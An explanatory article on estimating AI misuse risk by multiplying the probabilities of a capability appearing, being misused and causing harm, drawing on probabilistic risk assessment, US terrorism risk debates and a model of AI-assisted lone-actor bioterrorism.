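# Estimating AI misuse risk as the chance a capability appears times the chance it is misused

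## The formula and what it assumes

AI misuse risk is the chance that people deliberately use an artificial intelligence system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Developers, governments and outside researchers try to estimate this chance before they decide how to build, release or regulate such systems. For the most serious harms they have no past cases to count. One approach breaks the estimate into parts and multiplies them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give an example with three factors:

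P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

P stands for probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The capability factor depends on capability emergence, the first time an AI system can do a specified dangerous task to a specified standard. The misuse factor is the probability of conditional misuse, meaning that a person or group deliberately uses the capability to cause harm, given that it exists. The harm factor accounts for attacks that fail, or that succeed but do little damage.

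The formula comes from a much longer proposal to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Engineers use that method to estimate risk by assigning probabilities to the steps of accident sequences. Nuclear engineers, for example, use it to estimate how likely a chain of faults is to damage a reactor core. Wisakanto and colleagues call their three-factor version simplified, and they warn that assessors must consider how one step affects the next and how often the opportunity for each step comes up in the period being assessed. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote the formula and contrast it with their own approach, which puts a probability on each step of an attack. The contrast is slightly overstated, because Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to trace the path from an AI system to a harm step by step, and the three factors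 are the shortest version of that path.

No record exists of harm from a capability that no AI system has yet shown, so an assessor cannot estimate the risk from past cases, as an airline can by counting engine failures. The formula splits the question into parts for which evidence does exist. Test results and forecasts of AI progress help estimate whether the capability will appear. Knowledge of criminals, terrorists and states helps estimate whether it will be misused, and models of epidemics or economic losses help estimate the harm. A specialist in ransomware gangs can contribute without having a view on the pace of AI research. This separation is the formula's main attraction, but it also causes most of the formula's errors.

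"Capability exists" can also mean two different things. A finished system on a developer's servers either has the capability or doesn't, and the probability expresses doubt about what the tests missed. For AI in general over the next five years, the probability is a forecast. The assessment procedure of Wisakanto and colleagues allows for both by having assessors state whether they are judging a single build or a whole product line with its expected successors.

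### From the formula to a risk level

Wisakanto and colleagues put their method into a spreadsheet workbook. Assessors write a scenario, trace its steps, judge how bad and how likely the outcome would be, and record their reasons. They choose from probability bands because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would imply false precision.

Each likelihood band covers a tenfold range. Level 8, the highest, runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, level 7 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for things like perpetual motion machines, which are less likely than 1 in a trillion. The table leaves a gap between levels 1 and 0, but this matters little in practice. Familiar events help assessors choose a level. For example, a natural pregnancy with triplets belongs in level 5, and a lightning strike on a given person in a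 given year belongs in level 2.

Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, the third at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and the sixth at 500 million deaths. A grid then assigns each pair of likelihood and severity a risk level from 0 to 9.

The written record may be more useful than the number. For every scenario, the assessor notes the key assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and how much the estimate would change if a critical assumption changed. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor can enter that 30% as partial evidence for one step, after judging whether the test conditions resemble the scenario. According to the project's page, *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool*, users receive a report card with the combined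 findings and a fixed log of scenarios and assumptions for later comparison.

Two rules in the workbook push its results upward. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest estimate, and the report card shows the maximum risk level among the scenarios in each group. Wisakanto and colleagues do this so that averaging cannot hide a serious danger. This makes sense for a warning system, but the result may be higher than the team's best guess.

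Wisakanto and colleagues put no numbers through the three-factor formula, so the following case is invented. Suppose the scenario is an AI-assisted attack that causes at least $7 billion in damage within five years. The assessor puts the capability factor at 1 in 2, the misuse factor at 1 in 20 and the harm factor at 1 in 20:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800

That falls in likelihood level 6, and with severity level 3 the grid gives risk level 5.

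Splitting the estimate into factors does not by itself make it more certain. Suppose the assessor gives only a range for each factor, 0.1 to 1 for the capability factor and 0.01 to 0.1 for each of the other two. Multiplying the lower ends gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1 in 100. Each range spans one order of magnitude, but their product spans three, so the risk level could be anything from 3 to 5.

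### When the product is exact

A conditional probability is a probability within a restricted set of cases. If we picture the earlier invented example as 8,000 equally likely versions of the next five years, the capability exists in 4,000 of them. In 200 of those 4,000, somebody misuses it, and in 10 of those 200, the misuse causes the damage in question.

The probability of misuse across all 8,000 futures is 200 in 8,000, or 2.5%. The probability of misuse given that the capability exists is 200 in 4,000, or 5%. The number of bad futures is the same, but the set of futures is smaller. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

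P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). A third event C extends this to the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Let A be the existence of the capability, B its misuse and C the harm. Nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist, so "given misuse" already includes "given that it exists", and the chain rule reduces to the formula of Wisakanto and colleagues. It gives 10 in 8,000, or 1 in 800, as before.

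Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result, however strongly the events depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the previous event and all of them refer to the same period. People sometimes object that multiplying assumes the events are independent, but it requires only these two conditions. The difficulty is in supplying numbers that meet them.

Estimating each factor separately can make the result wrong. For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. The capability has a 10% chance of existing if progress is slow and a 90% chance if it is fast, which makes 50% overall. If the capability exists, the chance of misuse is 2% with slow progress and 20% with fast progress, because more groups can then get hold of powerful systems. A specialist on attackers who never discusses AI progress with the forecasters might average the two misuse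 figures and report 11%, so the product of the first two factors would be 5.5%. But if the capability exists, progress was probably fast, which makes misuse more likely. The misuse factor should therefore be 18.2%, and the product 9.1%.

An assessor can also get a factor wrong by holding it fixed when people would respond to the new capability. Suppose an expert estimates how many criminals would use the capability if it were added to today's world. By the time it exists, its developer may have added safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, access limits or monitoring), and possible victims may have improved their defences. Attackers may have learned from earlier failures or chosen softer targets, a problem familiar from US terrorism risk formulas of 2006 to 2011. The misuse factor in the chain rule covers all these changes because it refers to the world as it will be once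 the capability exists. The expert's estimate omits them, and the omission can't be detected from the calculation.

The two estimates may also cover different periods. Suppose the 50% for the capability covers five years, while the expert who gave 5% for misuse meant a single year. At 5% a year, the chance of misuse within the five years would be about 23% if the capability arrived on the first day, but about 0.4% if it arrived with a month to go. The right misuse factor averages over all the possible arrival dates, which neither expert has provided. A model of AI-enabled computer worms deals with this by including time in the formula. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors fix one time frame at the start, such as one year or five, and convert any estimate that uses a different one. This makes the mismatch visible, but assessors still have to do the averaging themselves.

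### Total risk and added risk

Even with perfect inputs, the product covers only harm that runs through the AI capability. People broke into networks before AI systems could help them, and some would go on doing so if the capability never arrived. The probability of the same harm without the AI capability is the baseline risk. Counting both kinds of future gives the total:

Total risk = P(capability) × P(harm, given capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm, given no capability)

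To find what AI adds, subtract the risk in a world where the capability is certain not to exist, which is P(harm, given no capability). Since P(capability) and P(no capability) sum to 1, the terms collapse to:

Added risk = P(capability) × [P(harm, given capability) − P(harm, given no capability)]

The three-factor product equals neither of these in general. In the invented case, the probability of harm through AI misuse, given the capability, is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the baseline is 0.1% over the same five years, what AI adds depends on who the AI-assisted attackers are. They may all be newcomers who would have done nothing without AI, while the old attackers carry on as before. Or the old attackers may all have switched to AI, so the 0.25% includes harm they would have caused anyway.

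| Invented case, over five years | AI-assisted attackers are all newcomers | Old attackers all switch to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, given the capability | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| Total risk | 0.225% | 0.175% |
| Risk added by AI | 0.125% | 0.075% |
| Three-factor product | 0.125% | 0.125% |

(The 0.35% leaves out the tiny chance that both kinds of attack succeed.) The product matches the added risk with newcomers but overstates it by two thirds with switchers. In both columns, it is lower than the total risk. A government needs the total to decide how much to spend on defence. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs something closer to the added risk, and should not present the product as that figure.

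The difference in the brackets can be negative. If defenders gain more from a capability than attackers do, harm is less likely with the capability than without it, but the three-factor product is still positive.

Futures with the capability will probably differ from those without it in many other ways, such as having more computing power, different laws and more money in the AI industry. Some of the difference in risk may come from these factors rather than from the capability. To measure the capability's own effect, an assessor has to compare two futures that are alike in everything else, and no data set contains such a pair.

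Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without one. Baselines are often easier to study than hypothetical capabilities. Murray and colleagues note that even for biological weapons, where data are thin, the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. Uplift describes only ability, and turning it into added risk requires knowing how many people would use the new ability, so the misuse factor is still needed.

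### Estimating the misuse factor

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) was an early attempt to organise the evidence on misuse. It proposes three stages for researchers to judge whether bad actors are likely to use a given system for a given malicious purpose: plausibility, performance and observed use. It mainly covers people using AI as a tool, with little on systems that act by themselves.

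Plausibility means that the system can do the task even once. Red teams do most of the work of testing this, and they can do it before release. Their main problem is that failing to find an ability does not show that it is absent, because a better prompt, extra software tools or further training may bring it out. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, in which testers should treat the misuse as plausible if the system is close enough that known improvements could enable it to do the task. Evidence about plausibility mostly informs the capability factor.

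Performance is how well the system does the task, how reliably and at what cost, compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters most. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise had not tested whether the chatbot did better than an ordinary search engine. Later studies that did measure this uplift had less clear results. Kreps and Kriner used a more informative design to study a different misuse. They sent letters written by humans and by an AI system to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often. This suggests that someone could fake public opinion this way at scale.

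Both factors depend on what "capability exists" means. If it means that a system has succeeded once in a laboratory, the capability factor is high and the misuse factor should be low, since few criminals want a tool that usually fails. If it means that a system succeeds cheaply and reliably, the capability factor falls and the misuse factor rises. Either definition can give a correct product, but only if both factors use the same one, which is easy to get wrong when different experts supply the two numbers.

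Goldstein and Sastry argue that bad actors are unlikely to choose a system that offers no uplift over their existing tools. This is reasonable for systems that are expensive or awkward to use, but people may well use a free chatbot out of convenience, as they would a search engine. Misuse would then be frequent but add almost no risk, so counts of misuse are a poor guide to how much risk AI adds unless somebody also measures uplift.

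Observed use is the only stage with direct evidence of what attackers do. That evidence can come from companies monitoring their own services, journalists' investigations and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry would have investigators ask who uses the system, what they use it for and how often. Predictions can be badly wrong on all three. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

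But this evidence becomes available only after people have access to the system, too late to inform the decision to release it. It is also incomplete, and more data may not fix that, because attackers who avoid detection probably differ from those who get caught. Misuse of today's systems also may not predict misuse of more capable ones.

The framework gives no method for turning the three stages into a probability. For future systems, Goldstein and Sastry suggest structured forecasting, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. They acknowledge that such forecasts often fail, citing a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of those papers, fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded.

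## US terrorism risk formulas, 2006 to 2011

US security analysts were multiplying factors to estimate the risk of deliberate attacks years before anyone did so for AI misuse. Their usual formula was:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given attack) × consequence

Analysts often shorten the formula to threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that somebody attempts a particular attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss in lives or money. Their product is the expected loss. If there is a 1% chance that terrorists attempt an attack, a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a successful attack would kill 2,000 people, the risk is 10 expected deaths. Unlike the three-factor AI formula, this one has no separate term for whether a capability exists, so any uncertainty about what terrorists can do has to be included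 in threat or vulnerability.

In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) called the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence a common expression for security risk. Analysts still use it. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, published a report that applies these three factors to AI.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

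After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) reports that Congress urged DHS to work with the national laboratories on assessing the threats, and the laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment. DHS came to use the method widely and required grant applicants to submit a matrix of threat against consequence.

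A 2004 presidential directive also required regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, with the first due by January 2006. According to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), DHS looked at three methods in early 2005, had experts review each, and again settled mainly on probabilistic risk assessment. The resulting assessment ranked biological agents by risk.

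The analysts built an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Each branch has a conditional probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path, by the chain rule. The tree was small by engineering standards, with 16 events and 74 branches. A NASA model of the Space Shuttle had 5,000 event trees and 2 million branches.

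Some of the events in the bioterrorism tree were decisions by terrorists, such as how often to start an attack. The analysts treated these decisions as random events, like the failure of a valve. Suppose experts judge that a group would choose agent X 70% of the time and agent Y 30% of the time. If the government then stockpiles a treatment for X, the group has a good reason to switch to Y, but the probability of X in the tree stays at 70% unless somebody changes it.

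DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The review appeared in 2008, and its conclusions are in a chapter of *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The reviewers objected that the probabilities of terrorists' choices did not depend on how much damage each choice would do, although many terrorists want to cause damage. They also found the epidemic modelling more detailed than the data could support. They thought the rankings were probably skewed by an amount nobody could work out, and they advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

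There is historical evidence that terrorists switch methods. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, cite a study which found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but that terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination instead. These attacks killed about as many civilians, so an assessor who looked only at hijackings would have overestimated the detectors' success.

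### When the factors move together

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised both the formula and the way DHS applied it. He took examples from RAMCAP, a framework DHS used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. He objected, among other things, that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors, which can reverse its rankings.

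Suppose, for example, that a port and a power station are equally valuable. The port's guards are alert on half of all days, when an attack would succeed 10% of the time, and slack on the other half, when it would succeed 90% of the time, so the average is 50%. An attack on the power station would succeed 50% of the time on any day. The chance of an attempt within a year is 10% at the port and 12% at the power station. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the average chance of success gives 5% for the port and 6% for the power station, so the power station ranks first. But if attackers can see when the port's guards are slack and attack only then, the port's true figure is 10% × 90%, or 9%, and it should rank first.

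The chain rule still holds, because the probability of success given an attack on the port is 90%. But an inspector who visits on random days will report 50%. That figure is a fair description of the port's security, but it isn't the probability of success given an attack.

Cox also pointed out that risks estimated this way cannot be added across targets. Suppose a city has two electrical substations, and either could carry the full load. Losing one causes no blackout, so each scores close to zero, although losing both would be a disaster. Officials also cannot decide where to spend money from the scores alone, because money may do little to protect the target with the highest score.

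### The case for keeping the method

Ezell and colleagues wrote their 2010 article in response to the National Research Council. They agreed that the probability of an attack is the hardest factor to estimate, and that terrorists adapt. But they argued that officials already make decisions using intelligence about terrorists, and that describing that intelligence in vague words does not make it any more certain.

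A US intelligence report called a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When State Department staff asked what odds this meant, Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, answered 65 to 35 in favour. The staff had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked his co-authors what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against. Because the report gave no number, they had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the risk.

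Ezell and colleagues also suggested asking experts to compare likelihoods when absolute figures are too hard to estimate. An expert who can't say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still be able to say which of two kinds of attack is more likely, based on how difficult each would be.

On adaptation, they answered that every probability is conditional on what the assessor currently knows. An analyst estimates the chance of an attack given today's defences and intelligence about terrorists, and revises it when the defences change. They saw no fundamental difference between this and estimating the chance of an earthquake or an engine failure. But they cautioned that the analyst can rarely tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans because of it, so they recommended showing officials the revised estimate beside the old one.

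### Brown and Cox's counterexamples

Brown and Cox's 2011 article disputes the claim that there is no fundamental difference. In their first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may rank low for being unlikely to work. He therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks the experts ranked most likely do not happen. Better experts would not help, because if they foresaw his choice and moved that attack to the top, another attack would become third and he would choose that one.

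A different attacker may have little idea which attack would work, and so try the one that the defender rates most likely to succeed. The experts' ranking would then turn out to be right even if they had drawn it at random.

Both examples depend on the attacker knowing the ranking, which a government can keep secret. But the National Research Council assumed that major defence investments are too large to conceal, so an attacker might infer much of the ranking from the defences the government has built.

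Brown and Cox also showed that the success factor depends on the attacker's patience. As an invented example, suppose the chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Attackers who act as soon as it reaches 50% wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time, while those who wait until it reaches 90% take ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. An assessor who averages over all days gets 50%, which is too low for both groups.

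#### The two-plan example

Their most useful example does not require the attacker to know anything about the defender's analysis. The attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. Without any defence, a success with either plan would kill 1 million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths from a success with that plan to 100,000, or protect partly against both, which reduces them to 200,000 for either plan. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so he always picks plan B.

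A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend defending against B alone. Expected deaths would then be 0.6 × 100,000, or 60,000, compared with 0.6 × 200,000, or 120,000, if the defence were split.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, but can't find out the same about A. There is a 60% chance he learns that B will work, in which case he uses it and succeeds. There is a 40% chance he learns that B would fail. He then tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time, so the chance that events go this way and he succeeds is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The lives that each defence would be expected to save are:

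Defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Splitting the defence: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.12 × 800,000) = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives because of what the attacker may learn before he acts, even though the defender's information about the two plans has not changed.

Again, the formula would have worked with the right inputs. Once the attacker can research B, he attempts it only when it would succeed, so the chance of an attempt is 60% and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 100%. An analyst who enters 60% for the attempt but keeps the old 60% for success gets a 36% chance of a successful attack with B, when the true figure is 60%.

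Research by the attacker doesn't always change the best defence. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research, which could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80% and A's to 25% or 35%. B would still be the attacker's better choice in every case, so defending against B alone would be right.

AI misuse may be closer to the case with good research. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can often test it privately before committing to a plan, and switch to another tool if it refuses or answers poorly. The average success rate across everyone's attempts would then understate the success rate of the plans people carry out.

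#### Past attacks can point the wrong way

Historical data would seem to be a safer basis than expert opinion, but Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record of about 2,100 attacks that would mislead a defender:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

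Elite and ordinary attackers each succeed about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. The bottom row shows type A succeeding about four times as often overall, but only because elite attackers, who succeed more often with either type, mostly chose it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen defences against type A, and if that pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

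The example doesn't explain why elite attackers would have preferred type A when type B was easier for them. They might have had other reasons, such as cost, and an analyst would want to know them before predicting that better defences would make the attackers switch. This supports Brown and Cox's broader argument, since success rates alone cannot predict what attackers will do next.

### Planning for an attacker who chooses

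The National Research Council described three ways to model terrorists' choices as decisions. The simplest converts the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the terrorist has a choice, the model selects the option with the greatest expected damage, and experts supply probabilities only for events the terrorist does not control.

Another is a three-stage optimisation. The defender commits to a set of investments, the attacker observes them and chooses the most damaging attack still available, and the defender then uses what the investments put in place to limit the damage. The optimisation finds the investments that minimise the harm from the attacker's best choice. Cox recommended similar models with two stages. The calculation produces the probabilities of different attacks, so nobody has to guess them at the start.

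Suppose the attacker in the two-plan example can't do research, but can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects only against B, plan B would cause 60,000 expected deaths and plan A would cause 300,000, so the attacker chooses A. If the defender protects only against A, the attacker chooses B, with 600,000 expected deaths. If the defender splits the defence, the attacker's best option is B, with 120,000. The defender should therefore split the defence, although the conventional analysis would have recommended protecting only against B.

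The third proposal uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn payoffs and counts how often each defence comes out best. This helps officials avoid overlooking threats almost as serious as the top one. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options. A later hybrid called adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption, according to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*.

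All of these models need assumptions about what attackers want. The National Research Council assumed that terrorists try to maximise the same harm that the defender tries to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. This assumption is cautious, because the defender does better than the model predicts if terrorists want something else. But it can lead the defender to spend money guarding against attacks that no real group would want to carry out.

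Brown and Cox proposed robust optimisation for cases where the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out. Instead of settling on one probability for each attack, the defender lists all the probabilities that fit the known facts, and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the two-plan example, they considered an attacker who can research neither plan, only B, or both. (In the last case, he uses A if both would work, and does nothing if neither would.) Their numbers imply these expected deaths:

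| Defence | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| A only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, partly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In the worst case, the split defence does best, with 144,000 expected deaths compared with 342,000 for defending only B. But it leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker cannot do research.

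When the attacker can research both plans, he sometimes finds that neither would work and calls off the attack. He makes the fewest attempts in this case, but they all succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he can't do any research. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender faces the lowest risk in this case because some attacks are called off, but in this example, better information for the attacker never reduces the expected deaths under a split defence.

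### What survives of the argument

In a letter to the journal, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. That is true, but an analyst can still assign probabilities to what the attacker might know. Suppose she thinks there is some chance that he can research B, and that otherwise he can research neither plan. Averaging the first two columns of the table shows that she should defend only B if that chance is below 62.5%, and split the defence if it is higher. Ezell and colleagues defended this ordinary use of probability, and it accounts for an attacker who may know more than she does.

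The remaining disagreement is whether her estimate of that chance would be informative. If so, averaging makes better use of what she knows than preparing for the worst case. The split defence is safer if she is only guessing, because it does tolerably well whether the guess is right or wrong.

Brown and Cox had little faith in such estimates. They cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they summarised as showing that experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting international crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox replied by citing an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could nearly meet those standards by relying mainly on whether a conflict was already under way. Such a model is usually right because most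 situations continue, but it misses every new conflict and every ending. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, and it also matters for assessing AI misuse, because a harm that has never happened before would be a new event.

Poor forecasting is also a problem for the alternatives. Robust optimisation needs somebody to decide which attacks and which kinds of research are possible, and a best-response model needs somebody to decide what the attacker wants. The National Research Council acknowledged that decision theory and game theory both depend on expert judgement. With these methods, experts judge terrorists' aims and options rather than the odds of each choice. That may be easier, but Brown and Cox's examples do not test whether it is.

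Analysts can therefore still multiply the factors, provided they estimate the probabilities of attack and success from some account of how attackers choose. In 2007, McGill and colleagues had kept the formula but estimated the threat term from how attractive each attack would look to the attacker, so strengthening one target raised the estimated threat to others. It is a mistake, however, to ask experts for a fixed probability of attack and then use it to choose defences that would change that probability.

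Even when the chain of steps is reasonable, the answer can be almost anything, depending on the inputs. In 2006, Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, used an event tree to estimate a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, or about 3.4% a year. In 2008, John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, also multiplied the chances of success at successive steps and got less than one in three billion. Downes and Hobbs report his figure as an annual chance, which would make Bunn's about 100 million times higher. Long chains can easily produce such gaps, since twenty steps with a 90% chance each give 12% overall, while twenty steps with a one in three chance each give about one in 3.5 billion. Neither author had much evidence for his inputs. Bunn put the chance that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market would succeed at 20%, but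 Downes and Hobbs note that he had evidence from only two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and neither had succeeded. They conclude that no meaningful probability is available for nuclear terrorism, and that analysts should use these models to find the steps they disagree on and then research those steps.

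## A model of lone-actor bioterrorism

An AI system that teaches laboratory skills could help people who are already able to attempt a biological attack, and it could also make many more people able to attempt one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much this would matter for one kind of attack. Righetti, who studies national security risks at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, wanted to know what AI developers' biological test results imply about the danger to the public. His model assumes that the capability exists, so it sets the capability factor of the product to 1 and estimates the misuse and harm factors.

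In the model, the attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The attacker makes and releases a virus, and the outbreak kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, so it covers only part of the biological risk. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to help them.

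He defines the capability by two test results. The first test is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets to use the AI system. Access to AI must raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. In the second test, graduates using AI must write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in a 2023 study. The definition is demanding, but anyone estimating the capability factor knows exactly what to forecast.

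### The six parameters

The model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is willingness, which Righetti calls the radicalisation rate. He counts someone as willing if they would put at least a month of serious effort into such an attack in a given year. E is the probability that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

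Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and 200 million others. He has good data only for the size of the groups. For the PhD group, he starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant PhDs the United States awards each year. He counts only 16 years' worth of graduates, because the field used to be smaller and old skills go out of date. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives roughly 90,000, which he puts at about 100,000 and raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

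Laboratory success was harder to estimate. Righetti found no published experiment on how well non-experts do this kind of work, and the specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given novices a 0 to 5% chance and highly skilled people 55 to 75%. A survey Righetti helped run implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs. He settled on 1% and 20%.

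These figures depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at past terrorist plots, asked forecasters, and checked the answers against data on diets and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. Judging by the survey, almost two thirds of science graduates' present chance of success comes from the few who would persist for at least a year. An AI system would add many new attackers only if it enabled novices to succeed within three to six months, before most of them lose interest.

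For the practical obstacles, Righetti used reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest a starting rate. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 major heists (78%), but only 2 of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target (6%). Of 48 individuals in a database who sought biological agents, 10 obtained them (21%). From evidence like this, he put the success rate of novices in general at about 20%. But the chain rule requires the rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and they are probably more capable and determined than most. Several reviewers of an early draft pointed this out, and he raised the figure for the two less skilled groups. The new figure is 50% in the text, 33% in the summary table and 26% in the detailed tables.

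He put the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, with a range of 10 to 40%. He based this largely on private conversations with experts and withheld some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. He used the history of natural epidemics to estimate 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The rarest disasters strongly influence that figure. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this falls to 0.4 million to 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded.

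### Two sets of results

Righetti combined the inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value from each input's range 100,000 times. Without the capability, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. With it, the probability is about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. In the model, deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The US government values preventing a death at about $8.75 million, so the extra 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year.

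The higher figures assume that nobody adds new safeguards. They also assume that the capability exists, so they are not a forecast. If an assessor thinks the capability has a 50% chance of existing in a given year, AI adds half the difference between the two scenarios to that year's risk, or about 0.45 percentage points.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their combined median was 0.1% without the capability (range 0.01 to 1%) and 0.6% with it (range 0.1 to 3.3%). The specialists alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%. They expected the capability to create fewer new potential attackers than Righetti had estimated, leaving about 350,000 people able to carry out an attack rather than his 981,000.

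The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they gave their estimates, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Some reviewers also gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap, a disagreement that the medians don't show.

The author's results are easy to confuse with the reviewers'. The web abstract of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents an increase in probability from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damage. Those probabilities match the reviewers' medians. The abstract in the full report gives 0.15% and 1.0% instead.

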